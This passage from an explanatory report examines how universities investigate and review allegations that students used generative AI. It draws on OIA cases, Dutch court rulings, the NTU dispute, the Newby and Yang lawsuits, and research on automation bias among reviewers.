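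Students had more protection on paper than in practice. In its 2023 guidance, *Turnitin AI detection false positive risks*, ACU told staff not to use the detector as the only evidence for an allegation, and it repeated this in 2024. An earlier version of ACU's *Student Academic Misconduct Procedures* entitled students to see the relevant documents. Broadley said the university immediately dismissed cases that relied only on the detector, but under the staff guidance nobody should have referred those cases.

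The earlier procedures gave the lecturer five working days to refer a case, the integrity officer five to begin investigating, the student ten to respond and the officer ten more to decide. That adds up to 30 working days, or six weeks, plus any time the investigation took before the university notified the student. The nursing student whose transcript read "results withheld" waited six months. In a letter to another student, the university said 10 weeks was "well within the timeframe allowed" to issue an infringement and blamed high volumes and a staff shortage.

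Several students told the ABC that they had heard about the allegations against them at the end of the semester, with little time to respond. Under ACU's current procedure, staff should normally detect possible misconduct within three weeks of the assignment's due date. The earlier version had no such limit. Broadley acknowledged that investigations had not always been timely, expressed regret for the effect on some students and said the process had improved significantly.

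Delay did extra damage because the integrity team had to request a "Results Withheld" grade for a unit if an allegation was still under investigation at the end of the study period, regardless of the strength of the evidence. The current procedure keeps this rule. A university could reduce the harm by deciding final-year cases first, or by giving students who are applying for jobs a letter explaining that it has made no finding.

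White and Curtis recommend keeping investigations as short as possible to reduce students' distress. In England and Wales, the OIA considers it good practice to complete the initial investigation and formal stage within 60 days of making the allegation to the student.

### Talking to the student first

An early conversation can spare an honest student weeks of worry. If the lecturer in the General Strike essay case had asked which edition the student used, a formal notice might not have been necessary.

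A student may say something damaging before they understand the allegation. If a lecturer asks after class whether they used AI, the student might say yes, meaning that they used it to check their grammar, as the assignment allowed. If the lecturer writes down only that the student admitted using AI, a panel reading the note two months later could take it as a confession. It is much safer to ask a specific question about a quotation than a general question about AI.

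UNE Life's *Responding to an allegation of Academic Misconduct* (2026), a guide for students at Australia's University of New England, advises those who have heard that they are under investigation to wait for the official letter before doing anything. The guide strongly encourages them to respond once the letter arrives, in writing or at a meeting.

An informal meeting can still harm a student, who may arrive expecting a chat and end up giving evidence. The University of Melbourne's student magazine, Farrago, reports that academic integrity officers ask many students for drafts, editing histories and spoken explanations in informal meetings, especially in AI cases. The student union's advocacy service said some students had been wrongly accused.

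Before interviewing a student, Oxford investigators must warn them that they do not have to answer questions, that the university may use their answers as evidence, and that a later hearing may take a refusal to answer into account. The warning lets the student weigh the risks of answering against those of staying silent. If Oxford offers a student the chance to accept a breach, it must explain the implications, normally before the investigation begins.

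At Algonquin College in Canada, the teacher meets the student before submitting an incident report. The college's *Alleged Academic Misconduct Report Procedure* requires the teacher to explain the information behind the concern, which is fairer than opening with a general question. But the student has only three working days to respond, and getting an appointment with an adviser could take that long.

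A reasonable compromise would be to let an early conversation clear a student but not count against them. The lecturer could ask about particular passages and close the case if the answers were convincing. Otherwise, the university would send a full notice, and the student would answer it afresh after taking advice. The university would lose some early confessions, but students who had broken the rules could still admit it after the notice, and the university could give them credit for that when choosing a penalty.

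The lecturer should keep a short record even if the conversation ends the matter. The OIA advises against handling disciplinary matters entirely informally and without records. If the detector flags the student's next essay, the student may also need to show that a lecturer accepted their earlier explanation.

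## Interviews, drafts and earlier writing as evidence

Most of the evidence about who wrote an essay comes from the student. Staff can hold an authorship interview (often called a viva in Britain) to test whether the student understands the work and can explain how they made it. They can ask for process evidence, meaning notes, drafts, version histories and other records of how the student worked. They can also check the references, compare the essay with earlier ones and consider anything the student has admitted. Any of these can make an honest student look guilty, so staff need to hear the student's explanation before they decide.

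### Interviews

An interviewer should ask about both the essay's subject and how the essay was written. A student can learn to explain an essay that AI wrote, and students often can't recall much of their own work after handing it in. It is harder to prepare false answers about the writing process, such as why the student dropped a source or what the first introduction looked like.

In OIA case CS072502, Turnitin had identified substantial amounts of AI-generated content in an international student's coursework. The provider held a viva, concluded that the student did not understand the coursework well and had not shown that it was their own, and gave it zero. The student appealed, saying that a long gap between submission and viva had affected their recall. They had used Grammarly but believed this was allowed because English was not their first language. The provider rejected the appeal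 because "the grounds had not been met".

The OIA upheld the complaint. The provider had relied solely on the viva, which tested the student's knowledge of the subject but gave them no chance to explain how they had worked on the assignment. The provider had shared none of its evidence beforehand. Its own procedures required it to invite the student to offer mitigation in writing or discuss the allegation in person, but it had not done so. It also had not adequately explained the finding or the penalty.

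A poor interview is weaker evidence of AI use than it feels to the interviewer. Suppose, using invented figures, that five weeks after submission one in five honest students would do badly, compared with half of those who had used AI. A bad interview would then multiply the odds of AI use by only 2.5. The odds would rise even less if honest students had forgotten more of their work, which is why the OIA tells providers to consider how long ago the student completed it.

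Speaking also takes different skills from writing. A student working in a second language may have spent an hour writing a paragraph with a dictionary and be unable to reproduce it aloud on the spot. Some disabilities affect speech or memory, and anxiety can make students forget things they know well or miss the interview altogether. An interviewer can reduce these problems by sending the student the relevant passages in advance, letting them consult the essay, allowing long pauses and accepting written answers.

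Interviewing a whole class avoids singling out students whose work a detector has flagged. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Prompt and punishment* describes a computer networking course at Seoul National University that banned generative AI. The professor, Park Kyoung-soo, asked students who had used it to come forward, then interviewed all 62 students. Some could not explain code they had submitted. The department's student government objected that code written by people can resemble AI-generated code, but Park replied that all 36 students he penalised had admitted using AI.

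A student facing an interview should reread the essay, bring any notes and ask which passages the interviewer wants to discuss. Saying "I don't remember" is better than guessing, especially if the student can check afterwards and reply in writing.

### Notes and drafts

Notes and drafts are most useful when they show the student changing their mind. A chatbot is less likely to have written the essay in one go if the plan contains a section that never reached the essay, or if a draft has a tutor's comments and the student's attempts to deal with them. A tidy outline is weaker evidence, because a chatbot can produce one too. A student can also write notes after the allegation, so it helps to have a dated record, such as an email to a supervisor with the draft attached.

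Notes also need to address the specific suspicion. Erasmus Magazine's *AI in thesis is not always fraud, rules highest education court* describes a European Law student in Maastricht whose literature reviews contained wrong years, titles, page numbers and journal names. She denied using AI and said she had been short of time, had a poor internet connection, and had relied on her memory and incomplete notes. She also had dyslexia, among other conditions. She gave her old notes to the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for higher education, to show where the errors came from, but the judge could not find the errors in them and decided that fraud was the best explanation.

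Dutch universities must prove fraud "beyond reasonable doubt", a higher standard than the balance of probability usually applied in England and Wales. The best available explanation does not always meet that standard. But the student's notes did not explain the errors, although she had said they did.

### Version histories and file metadata

A version history records when text entered a document and how it changed. If an essay grew over two weeks, with deletions and rewritten paragraphs, the student probably did not simply paste it from a chatbot, though they could still have read AI text on a phone and typed it in. A large block of pasted text may come from the student's own work in another program, and the best way to show this is to provide the document they copied it from. A student should also offer access to the file, because screenshots leave out the changes made between them.

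File metadata, such as the author's name and dates, is usually weaker evidence. The name may belong to whoever set up the laptop, and the creation date may be the day the student copied the file to a new folder. If the metadata is misleading, a student can point to dates from other records, such as a cloud backup or an email attachment.

### Earlier writing

A sudden change in vocabulary, sentence structure or citation habits is a reason to ask questions, but the student may have followed last term's feedback. An essay written at home should read better than an exam answer written in 40 minutes, so staff should compare similar kinds of work.

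Assessors should also compare the disputed essay with more than one earlier piece, because someone who already suspects a student can probably find one that looks different among a dozen old essays. The student can respond by pointing to earlier work that resembles the disputed essay, or to the feedback that made them change their style.

### False references

An invented source is better evidence than a change of style because anyone can check whether it exists, but how it got into the essay is harder to establish. Metro's *Veel AI-spookbronnen in wetenschappelijke artikelen* (2026) reports on an investigation of more than 100,000 journal publications by the magazine De Groene Amsterdammer and Utrecht University's Data School. The share of articles citing non-existent research rose from one in 1,400 in 2023 to one in 200 in early 2026. Some of the researchers responsible said they had used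 AI only to alphabetise or restyle their reference lists. Others had asked it for sources to support their claims and had not always checked that the sources existed.

A marketing student at the University of Groningen said that ChatGPT had garbled the references in his master's thesis when he used it to tidy them at the end. The examination board found fraud, invalidated his results for the thesis course and excluded him from it for a year. The university's appeal board agreed in March 2026 (*CBE Z26002057 Fraude*). It rejected his explanation because a version he had submitted two weeks before the final one already contained incorrect references.

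The Council of State overturned the decision. Eight of the 11 disputed references matched real sources in an earlier version of the list, according to OOG TV's *AI maakt zooitje van scriptie RUG-student* (2026). The court traced the other three to real articles, one of which the student's supervisor had emailed to him. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026) adds that the judge found three sources himself "after a simple search". The university now has to mark the thesis, and the examiner can decide how much the carelessness affects the mark.

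The court was less lenient with a student at Erasmus University Rotterdam who had used AI to compile her bibliographies from scratch. Her course allowed AI only if students declared their prompts and what they had used, but she had submitted no declaration for one assignment and an incomplete one for another. The number of errors also matters. Punt.'s *Raad van State* (2026) describes a law student at Inholland, a Dutch university of applied sciences, whose graduation plan had errors in more than half of its references. The court agreed that this was fraud.

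By contrast, an appeal board at Tilburg University cleared a law student who had two faulty references, as Omroep Brabant's *Tilburg University recht student vrijgesproken van scriptiefraude* reports. One had the right author, year and journal but the wrong title. A student accused over faulty references should list each one with the real source, the mistake and how it happened.

Challenging the detector's reliability will not help much if the references are false. Gulf News' *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme* describes a law student who argued that AI-detection software was unreliable. Dubai's Court of Cassation held that this argument did not invalidate the other evidence, which included court rulings in his thesis that did not exist or that he had presented incorrectly.

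In OIA case CS072505, the provider did not explain why the postgraduate's correct sources and earlier drafts did not persuade it that the false references in the essay were mistakes. The student's internal appeal argued only that the penalty was disproportionate, but the OIA still examined the reasoning behind the finding. It said that without more detailed reasons it was difficult to conclude that the decision was reasonable.

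### Admissions

An admission can settle a case, provided staff record exactly what the student admitted. In OIA case CS072504, the international student said in a viva that they had used Google to find synonyms. The panel had a full transcript, yet the provider claimed that the student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase texts. The OIA found no admission of unauthorised translation or AI paraphrasing in the records of either the viva or the panel hearing.

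The provider's procedures also said it would ask for notes, plans and earlier versions so that students could demonstrate how their work developed, but it did not consider any such material. It had not shown what evidence led the panel to find AI misconduct. The student had to retake the module and lost 10% from their overall degree mark. The OIA accepted the separate finding of collusion as reasonable, but recommended that the provider reconsider the allegations and let the student submit a new statement.

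The admission in OIA case CS072503 was much clearer. The student told the examiners during a viva that they had used AI to help write their dissertation, and agreed that they had not referenced the AI material. They had also left it off the provider's form for declaring and describing AI use. The student was given a mark of zero and complained that they had received no credit for their honesty or their work.

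The OIA rejected the complaint. The provider had considered the student's admission, draft notes, and written and spoken responses, and had checked the AI use against its policy. The student knew the rules, partly from an earlier misconduct case. Honesty in the viva might have justified a lighter penalty, but it could not replace the missing declaration.

A student who admits to limited AI use may not realise that the rules ban it. *AI-student vergeet AI-sporen te wissen* (Punt., 2026) describes a student at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam who left the phrase "thought for 4 seconds" in her answers. She said she had used AI only to translate and improve the wording. But the assignment banned all AI use, so the court upheld her mark of zero.

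Staff can also rely too heavily on what students say before the students understand the case against them. At Avans, another Dutch university of applied sciences, an examination committee interviewed the members of a group individually, and they said they had used AI. The committee found plagiarism based on those statements alone, although the assignment allowed disclosed AI use and one student said she did not know what she had done wrong. According to Punt.'s *Cobex* (2026), the appeal board ruled in her favour. The students had learned of the suspicion and its possible consequences only during the interviews, and nobody had told them that they did not have to answer. The committee conceded that it would not have had enough evidence without the statements.

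In Seoul, Park gave zeros only on the affected assignments to the 25 students who came forward early, and a D minus for the whole course to the 11 who confessed in interviews. This rewards honesty, but it could tempt an innocent student to confess. An interviewer should therefore ask which tool the student used, on which passage and for what purpose, and check whether the answers fit the work. The student should ask for a copy of the notes or transcript and correct any mistakes in writing straight away.

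### The dispute at Nanyang Technological University

In 2025, three students at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore got zero for an assignment in a course on health, disease outbreaks and politics. NTU (2025) said it began investigating them in April over non-existent citations. According to its School of Social Sciences, quoted in Mothership's *NTU fails 3 students for GenAI usage* (2025), the instructor had explicitly banned AI tools for written assignments, and the students presented their case in a formal review. The school said two students admitted using generative AI, while the third said they did not know that their tool, advertised as an essay-writing service, was generative AI.

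The students disputed much of this. One told Mothership that she had made three citation mistakes and used an online tool to alphabetise her references. She said she had submitted her drafts and Google Docs version history, and Must Share News' *NTU gives zero marks to 3 students for using AI tools* also mentions a Draftback recording of her entire writing process. She claimed NTU refused to review this evidence. A second student said she had used ChatGPT to organise her bibliography and for background research, but not to write the essay. Both said they had not had a fair hearing.

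NTU rejected the second student's appeal request because she had admitted using generative AI. She pointed out that the instructor had banned AI in the "development or generation of the essay", and said she was being "punished for honesty", according to Mothership's *2 NTU students who allegedly used GenAI appeal 'academic fraud' penalty* (2025). Background research is arguably part of developing an essay, but alphabetising a finished bibliography is much harder to fit under that ban.

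Malay Mail (2025) reports that the first student paid S$40 to appeal and demonstrated her writing process to a faculty panel in a two-hour consultation. She said the panel agreed that her citation sorter was not generative AI. NTU replied that the consultation was not meant to reach conclusions about her case.

On 19 July, NTU (2025) announced that an appeal panel had upheld one student's zero after finding 14 instances of false citations or data in her essay. The panel said these were not mere typographical errors. She was presumably the student with the citation sorter, since NTU had accepted that student's appeal for review.

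By one account, her essay contained three small mistakes; by the other, it contained 14 false citations or pieces of data. Her version history could show that she typed the essay, but not that her sources exist. Resolving the disagreement requires looking up all 14, as the Dutch judge did with the Groningen references.

NTU had two possible allegations against the student: that she used AI, and that she cited sources that do not exist. It treats the second as serious misconduct in itself, so even proof that she wrote the essay without AI might not have cleared her. A student in that position needs to know which allegation to answer.

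### Reasons for a decision when the evidence conflicts

Suppose that the student with the General Strike essay goes to a hearing. The lecturer suspects that AI drafted paragraphs 4 to 7, and the version history shows that the student pasted them in the night before the deadline. But the student has handwritten notes for those paragraphs and explains them well in an interview. A decision-maker might write:

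> The department alleges that you used AI to draft paragraphs 4 to 7, when the assignment allowed it only for spelling and grammar. It has to show that this is more likely than not, and I find that it has not. The version history counts against you, because you typed the rest of the essay over nine sessions but pasted in these four paragraphs at 11.40 pm the night before the deadline. You say you wrote them on your phone and later deleted the file. I cannot check that, and text from a chatbot could have been pasted in the same way. Your handwritten notes count in your favour, because they contain the main argument of all four paragraphs, with page numbers that I have checked. You sent a classmate a photograph of them nine days before the deadline, so you did not write them in response to the allegation. Your photographs of the book show that the first disputed quotation is real and that you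 used a different edition. Neither of us can find the second quotation, which AI may have invented or you may have copied down wrongly. In the interview, you explained why the miners stayed out after the Trades Union Congress called off the strike, and why you had moved that point to paragraph 6. You could not remember where you found the second quotation, but I give that little weight because five weeks had passed. The lecturer thinks these paragraphs are more fluent than your last essay, but so is paragraph 9, which the version history shows you rewrote over four days. Turnitin's detector highlighted paragraph 9 too, so I give its score of 62% little weight. You may have used AI, but given the dated notes and your explanation, I am not persuaded that you probably did. I will record no misconduct, and the marker can treat the missing quotation as a referencing error.

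The photograph matters most here because it dates the notes. Without it, the student could have written them after receiving the allegation, and another decision-maker could reasonably have found against the student. That decision would need to be just as detailed and explain why the notes were unconvincing. The OIA also expects providers to explain the penalty and why a lighter one would not be enough.

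These reasons take perhaps an hour to write. A student who loses can use them to see whether the decision-maker overlooked a document or misunderstood an answer.

### Should students have to record their work?

Evidence of how students produced their work may become routine as universities give up AI detectors. CNA's *NTU to stop using 'fundamentally unreliable' AI detector from 2027* (2026) reports that NTU will no longer rely on AI scores as evidence of misconduct. The university told staff by email that it was moving from "automated surveillance" to assessment through "transparent process-oriented documentation".

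Students might reasonably ask whether recording their writing process is just another form of surveillance. A detector examines the finished essay, whereas a full recording shows every false start and the hours at which the student worked. Students who write by hand or share a computer will have worse records. Keeping records may also become compulsory in practice. Once most students can produce a version history, a panel may become suspicious of anyone who can't, even though the university still has the burden of proof.

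The main reply is that honest authors need more than their word as evidence. The Groningen student could show that his sources were real partly because he had an earlier reference list. Many word processors save previous versions automatically, so keeping such a record takes almost no effort, and nobody has to look at it unless there is a dispute.

There is good reason to keep ordinary drafts, but little reason to make students film their screens. A determined cheat can type out AI text slowly, with a few deletions, while honest students have to record themselves writing every essay. Universities should tell students at the start of a course which records are worth keeping, and ask to see them only if there is a specific concern. A student who has no records should be allowed to explain the work in an interview instead.

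## Who reviews the decision and whether review can change it

Dated notes and a full version history help a student only if the reviewer can change the result. A review is effective when the reviewer is independent of the first decision, sees all the evidence, is competent to interpret it, has enough time and has the authority to reverse the result. These five conditions are a working test, not an official standard, although the ICO also asks for access, competence and authority in its draft guidance on automated decisions.

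### How a review fails

A reviewer who made the original decision can correct it only by admitting a mistake. The professor who heard the Houston-Downtown senior's first appeal was in that position. Passing the case to a colleague helps less if the colleague simply trusts the professor's judgement. A reviewer can reduce that risk by reading the student's work before reading the first decision-maker's reasons.

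A reviewer who receives only the accuser's report can check whether it is coherent, but not whether it is true. The reviewer should therefore also receive the essay, the assignment instructions, the full detector report and everything the student sent in, even material the first decision-maker thought irrelevant.

A competent reviewer needs to know what an AI detector's score measures. Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, a law firm's guidance for universities, describes a detector's percentage as the likelihood that somebody used AI. Turnitin's percentage does not mean that, and a reviewer who thinks a Turnitin score of 100% means certainty will see little reason to read the student's drafts.

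It also helps if the reviewer knows the subject. In the Dubai case, an expert appointed by the Court of Appeal found the false court rulings in the law student's thesis. Gulf News reports that the student accused the expert of going beyond the assignment by examining the thesis's content and legal references. The Court of Cassation disagreed because checking the references was relevant to the work's integrity. An expert who knew only about detection software might have missed the most damaging evidence.

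A reviewer who meets every other condition may still not have enough time to check the evidence. In ten minutes, a reviewer can read the score and the accusation but can't look up 11 references.

Even a senior reviewer may lack the authority to change a decision. A reviewer who may check only whether the procedure was followed cannot correct a wrong finding reached through the proper procedure. Authority may also be split between reviewers and teaching staff. A misconduct office might clear a student while the lecturer still controls the mark, and the student would then need a second decision to remove the zero.

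### Newby v. Adelphi University

Orion Newby, who has autism, started at Adelphi University, a private institution on Long Island, in August 2024 and joined its support programme for autistic students. In November he submitted an essay for a world civilisation course, after getting help from one of the programme's tutors. Professor Micah Oelze gave it a zero. Marber (2026) describes what happened next in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, the judgment that ended the dispute.

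Oelze met with Newby and asked whether he had used Grammarly to write the essay. Newby denied it. The same day, Oelze reported him to the academic integrity officer, Michael Lacombe, citing a Turnitin score of 100%. Newby sent Lacombe written objections and the results from two other detectors his parents had used, ZeroGPT and Grammarly's own. Both apparently put the chance of AI writing at 0%.

On 3 December Lacombe notified Newby that Oelze had found him responsible. Newby had to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or the university would put a hold on his registration. The notice surprised Oelze, who emailed Newby the next day to say he had expected Lacombe's team to consider the file and make its own decision. He wrote that the system instead seemed to treat students as responsible unless they contested the claim again.

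Newby appealed, saying he had not had a fair chance to be heard or an adviser of his choice. Lacombe rejected the appeal two days later. He wrote that a group of faculty had reviewed the report and found that Oelze's evidence and reasoning met the university's standards.

In July 2025 Newby went to court under Article 78, a New York procedure for challenging decisions by public bodies and some private institutions. A judge can annul a private university's disciplinary decision if it was arbitrary or if the university did not substantially follow its own rules. Marber found that Adelphi's decision failed both tests. Oelze's email undermined the accusation on which the rest of the case depended. Adelphi's code of conduct promised students an adviser and a meaningful opportunity to be heard, and Marber rejected the university's argument that only its separate academic integrity code applied.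 Lacombe had not considered the two contrary detector results. He had also decided the appeal of his own decision, which made the right to appeal meaningless.

The contrary results were not strong evidence. The family might have picked the most helpful ones, and the judgment does not show how accurate these two were. Lacombe could have rejected them for reasons like these if he had considered them.

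Marber annulled both the finding and the rejection of the appeal, ordered Adelphi to expunge the violation from Newby's record, and rescinded the sanction. Newby had also asked for his tuition and fees back. Marber denied every request that the judgment did not specifically address, so Newby apparently got no refund. The order does not mention the zero on the essay.

The court denied Adelphi's motion to dismiss and granted Newby's petition in the same order. Marber thought the papers set out the facts so fully that Adelphi did not need to file an answer first. Steptoe places the ruling at the motion-to-dismiss stage and reports that the court denied the motion, which could suggest that the case still had to be decided. Steptoe also mentions a misconduct hearing, but the judgment describes only a meeting with the professor and an exchange of messages. Another law firm's summary, Liebert Cassidy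 Whitmore's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026), correctly reports that Newby won.

Judge Marber found that the university had no rational basis for its decision, but did not decide who wrote the essay. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* goes further than the ruling when it says the court found that Newby had not used AI.

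Newby is back at Adelphi with a clean record and expects to graduate in 2028, according to Dagens PS's *Skolan sade att jag AI-fuskade*, a Swedish article based on an interview in The Times. The article mentions no appeal by the university. It calls this the first known case in which a student successfully sued a university over an AI accusation. New York's Supreme Court is a trial court, so judges elsewhere do not have to follow the ruling.

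Newby's family spent more than $100,000 on the case. The penalty was only a workshop, but a second alleged offence could have led to expulsion. Adelphi might have resolved the dispute quickly if it had given the appeal to someone other than Lacombe and asked that person to read Newby's objections.

### Yang v. Neprash

Haishan Yang, a third-year doctoral student in health economics at the University of Minnesota, had a much fuller process and lost. In August 2024 he took an eight-hour qualifying exam that allowed course materials but banned AI. Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025) explains that the faculty graders thought his answers were unlike his earlier writing and contained ideas from outside the course. They compared the answers with ChatGPT's and found near-identical examples and phrasing, including several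 exact matches.

Yang denied the allegation in a 35-page response. *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reports that the university let him choose between a formal hearing and an informal resolution under which he would be expelled. He chose the hearing.

Five faculty members and students heard the case. An advocate represented Yang, and both sides presented exhibits and cross-examined witnesses. The panel unanimously found that Yang had probably used AI. Brown reports that it did not rely on AI-detection evidence. It trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI-written work, and also pointed to irrelevant sources and missing citations in his work and inconsistencies in his testimony. The university expelled Yang, and vice provost Scott Lanyon rejected his appeal. Yang also lost his student immigration status.

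Yang sued several university officials in federal court for over $4 million and reinstatement. The court dismissed the case on 31 October 2025. It held that he had received procedural due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, because he had detailed notice, an advocate, a full opportunity to present evidence and an appeal. It also considered his procedural claim premature because he had not yet exhausted his remedies under Minnesota law. The court rejected his other claim, that the decision itself was unconstitutionally arbitrary, because he had not shown bad faith or a substantial departure from academic norms.

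Reports differ on how the court dismissed the case. Liebert Cassidy Whitmore says the dismissal was without prejudice, meaning that Yang could bring the case again. Mealey's *Due Process Claim Dismissed In Expelled Student's AI Cheating Case* (2025) says the court dismissed the arbitrariness claim with prejudice, which would bar Yang from bringing that claim again. Both could be partly right if the court allowed Yang to refile only the premature procedural claim.

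The Minnesota Court of Appeals later upheld Yang's expulsion, on 2 February 2026. Yang had separately asked that court to review the university's decision, so the case was not an appeal from the federal judgment. Minnesota Lawyer's *Court of Appeals Digest* (2026) lists it as A25-0342.

In the state case, Yang complained that the panel had interrupted him, restricted his cross-examination and admitted an AI-probability score despite his objection. He also said he had received a link to some of the AI-generated evidence only at the end of the hearing. The judges replied that he had known about the AI evidence and the charges for months and had been able to contest them. They found no breach of the university's procedures and no proof that the decision-makers were biased.

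The panel's handling of new evidence still deserves criticism. Yang's advocate tried to generate new ChatGPT answers at the hearing, but the chair, JaneAnne Murray, stopped the demonstration because the committee "does not create new evidence". Such a rule is sensible because the other side cannot prepare for a live demonstration. But ChatGPT can answer the same question differently each time. A match with one answer is stronger evidence if the same phrases keep appearing, and weaker if students who did not use AI also wrote them. The panel could have adjourned and let both sides submit further tests.

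The panel's trust in the graders is also open to question. The admissions officers whom Isley and colleagues tested often suspected AI use in essays that people had probably written. Yang's graders had more evidence, including his earlier writing and the exact matches. The courts asked whether the process was fair and whether the evidence could support the finding. They did not have to decide how well the graders could recognise AI writing, and a fair panel with substantial evidence can still be wrong.

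Yang could invoke the Constitution because his university is public, whereas Newby relied mainly on what Adelphi, a private university, had promised its students. Yang's hearing would probably have met even the stricter standard that courts apply to disciplinary decisions. Newby might have had no constitutional claim even at a public university, because a workshop is such a light penalty.

Money may also have mattered. Newby had a lawyer, while Yang represented himself in the federal case, *Haishan Yang v. Hannah Neprash*. In February 2025, the judge struck out Yang's motion for a preliminary injunction because he had not filed all the documents the local rules required, and added that the motion would probably have failed anyway (Bryan, 2025).

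### Whether reviewers follow the software

An independent reviewer with all the documents may still defer to an AI system's score. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, tested this tendency in 27 radiologists, who assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists assessed about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from about 82% to about 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

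Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found no such deference to software in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, also from 2023. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Participants made decisions about teachers' employment after receiving a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and they were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The participants in the third experiment were civil servants. They took part soon after a scandal over the Dutch authorities' use of an algorithm in childcare benefits, so they may have been unusually wary of algorithms.

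These findings are compatible because the Dutch experiments compared the same advice from two sources, while the research on radiologists compared good advice with bad. People may follow a wrong score about as readily as wrong advice from a colleague. If so, replacing the detector with a lecturer's hunch would not make the reviewer more independent.

The order in which a reviewer sees the evidence also matters. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, from 2024, Ujué Agudo and colleagues had participants judge defendants in simulated criminal cases. Incorrect advice from a supposed AI system reduced their accuracy, especially if they received it before making their own judgement. A university could apply this at almost no cost by having the reviewer read the essay and the student's evidence and write down a provisional view before opening the detector's report. The reviewer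 would still know that something had triggered the case, but would form that first view without knowing the detector's score of 84%.

Giving reviewers more time may make the errors caused by wrong AI advice less severe, but not less frequent. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI. The AI improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct assessment. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it appeared to make the resulting errors worse.

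None of these experiments involved an academic integrity officer. A misconduct panel can question the student and usually has days to think, unlike a radiologist with a stack of images. But few lecturers have any training in reading detector reports, while radiologists train for years to read images. The size of the effect in misconduct cases is therefore unknown. Universities could measure it by giving reviewers essays that students had written under supervision, attaching a false high detector score to some of them and comparing the decisions.

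### What people want from a review

Students may care about more than accuracy. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Henrietta Lyons and colleagues asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithmic decision. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result, and they considered human review with participation the fairest option.

However, students do not always want a person to make the original decision. For the 2020 paper *Implications of AI (Un-)Fairness in Higher Education Admissions*, Frank Marcinkowski and colleagues surveyed 304 students at a German university, who on average rated algorithmic admissions decisions as fairer than human ones. Applicants may reasonably hope that software will treat everybody alike and still want a person to listen if it makes a mistake about them.

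However, perceived fairness is a poor measure of a review's quality. A polite reviewer who let every student speak but upheld every score would probably get better feedback than a brusque one who corrected mistakes. Newby complained partly about not being heard, telling The Times that he had kept asking to see the evidence and never felt that anybody listened. Listening to him would have helped, but somebody also had to act on what he said.

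### The people who investigate

Teachers who suspect misconduct have to police students they are also supposed to help. *Dealing with plagiarism in the academic community* (Vehviläinen, Löfström and Nevgi, 2018) reports interviews with Finnish university teachers, who described damage to their relationship with the student and strain over their duty to act as gatekeepers. The interviews predate ChatGPT, and AI cases may be harder on staff because a detector's score usually leaves more room for doubt than copied text does.

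Oelze had several of these roles at once. He taught Newby, knew that he was in the support programme, marked the essay, questioned him and reported him. He then advised Newby on how to contest the result and suggested what to write to Lacombe. The advice was kind, but the email containing it became the main evidence against the university's decision. If a teacher could hand a suspicion to somebody else and remain the student's teacher, both would be in a less awkward position.

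Separating these roles requires more staff, and the University of Victoria and Australian Catholic University (ACU) were already struggling with their caseloads.

If a proper investigation takes three hours, including reading the essay, checking references, hearing the student and writing reasons, then 6,000 cases, the total that ACU disputes, would take 18,000 hours. That is more than ten people working full time for a year. At 20 minutes per case, the work would need little more than one person. A university that employs only one or two people for such a caseload in effect limits how carefully they can review each case.

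Institutions can save reviewers' time more cheaply than by hiring ten people. If they close weak cases before anyone makes an allegation, there are fewer to investigate. Staff could also spend most of their hours on disputed cases with serious penalties and deal quickly with those in which a student freely admits a minor breach. But a light penalty does not always make a quick review safe, since Newby's penalty would have counted against him if he had faced a second accusation.

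### What reversal rates reveal

Outsiders can examine the appeal figures that some universities publish, but a reversal rate is hard to use as a measure of quality because it depends heavily on what counts as an appeal. At Cambridge in 2024-25, 14% of all exam review requests succeeded, compared with 31% of those the university investigated. A university could raise the second figure just by turning away more requests at the first check.

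Even with a consistent definition, the rate depends on how many first decisions were wrong, which students appeal and how well the reviewer detects mistakes. The four universities in the table are invented. Each makes 1,000 misconduct findings, and every reversal corrects a wrong finding.

| University | Wrong findings | Appeals | Reversals | Reversal rate | Wrong findings that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
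| A | 10 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 5 |
| B | 200 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 195 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 30 | 50% | 20 |
| D | 300 | 60 | 30 | 50% | 270 |

A and B could both cite their low rate of successful appeals as a good sign, but B has left 195 innocent students with a misconduct finding. C and D both reverse half of the decisions they review, but C corrects most of its mistakes, while D's reviewers see few of its mistakes.

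Real figures are even harder to interpret because reviewers also make mistakes, and a lenient panel might reverse findings against students who did cheat. Students who don't understand the procedure, can't find an adviser or received only a light penalty are less likely to appeal, even if they did nothing wrong. The court cases are even less representative, since few students can spend $100,000 or run a federal lawsuit themselves.

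A university can learn more from why appeals succeed than from how often they do. If ten appeals succeed because students never saw the detector report, the university knows it needs to share those reports. But if it allows appeals only on procedural grounds, it can't learn from them how often panels relied on incorrect detector results.

A better test would include students who did not appeal. Each year, a university could take a random sample of closed cases, including those it dismissed, and have an outside reviewer decide them again without seeing the original outcome. The reviewer could also be wrong, so a disagreement would not prove which decision was right. But if reviewers cleared one in five of the students panels had found guilty, the university would have reason to re-examine those cases, whatever its reversal rate on appeal.

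## Challenging automated marks, exam monitoring and predicted grades

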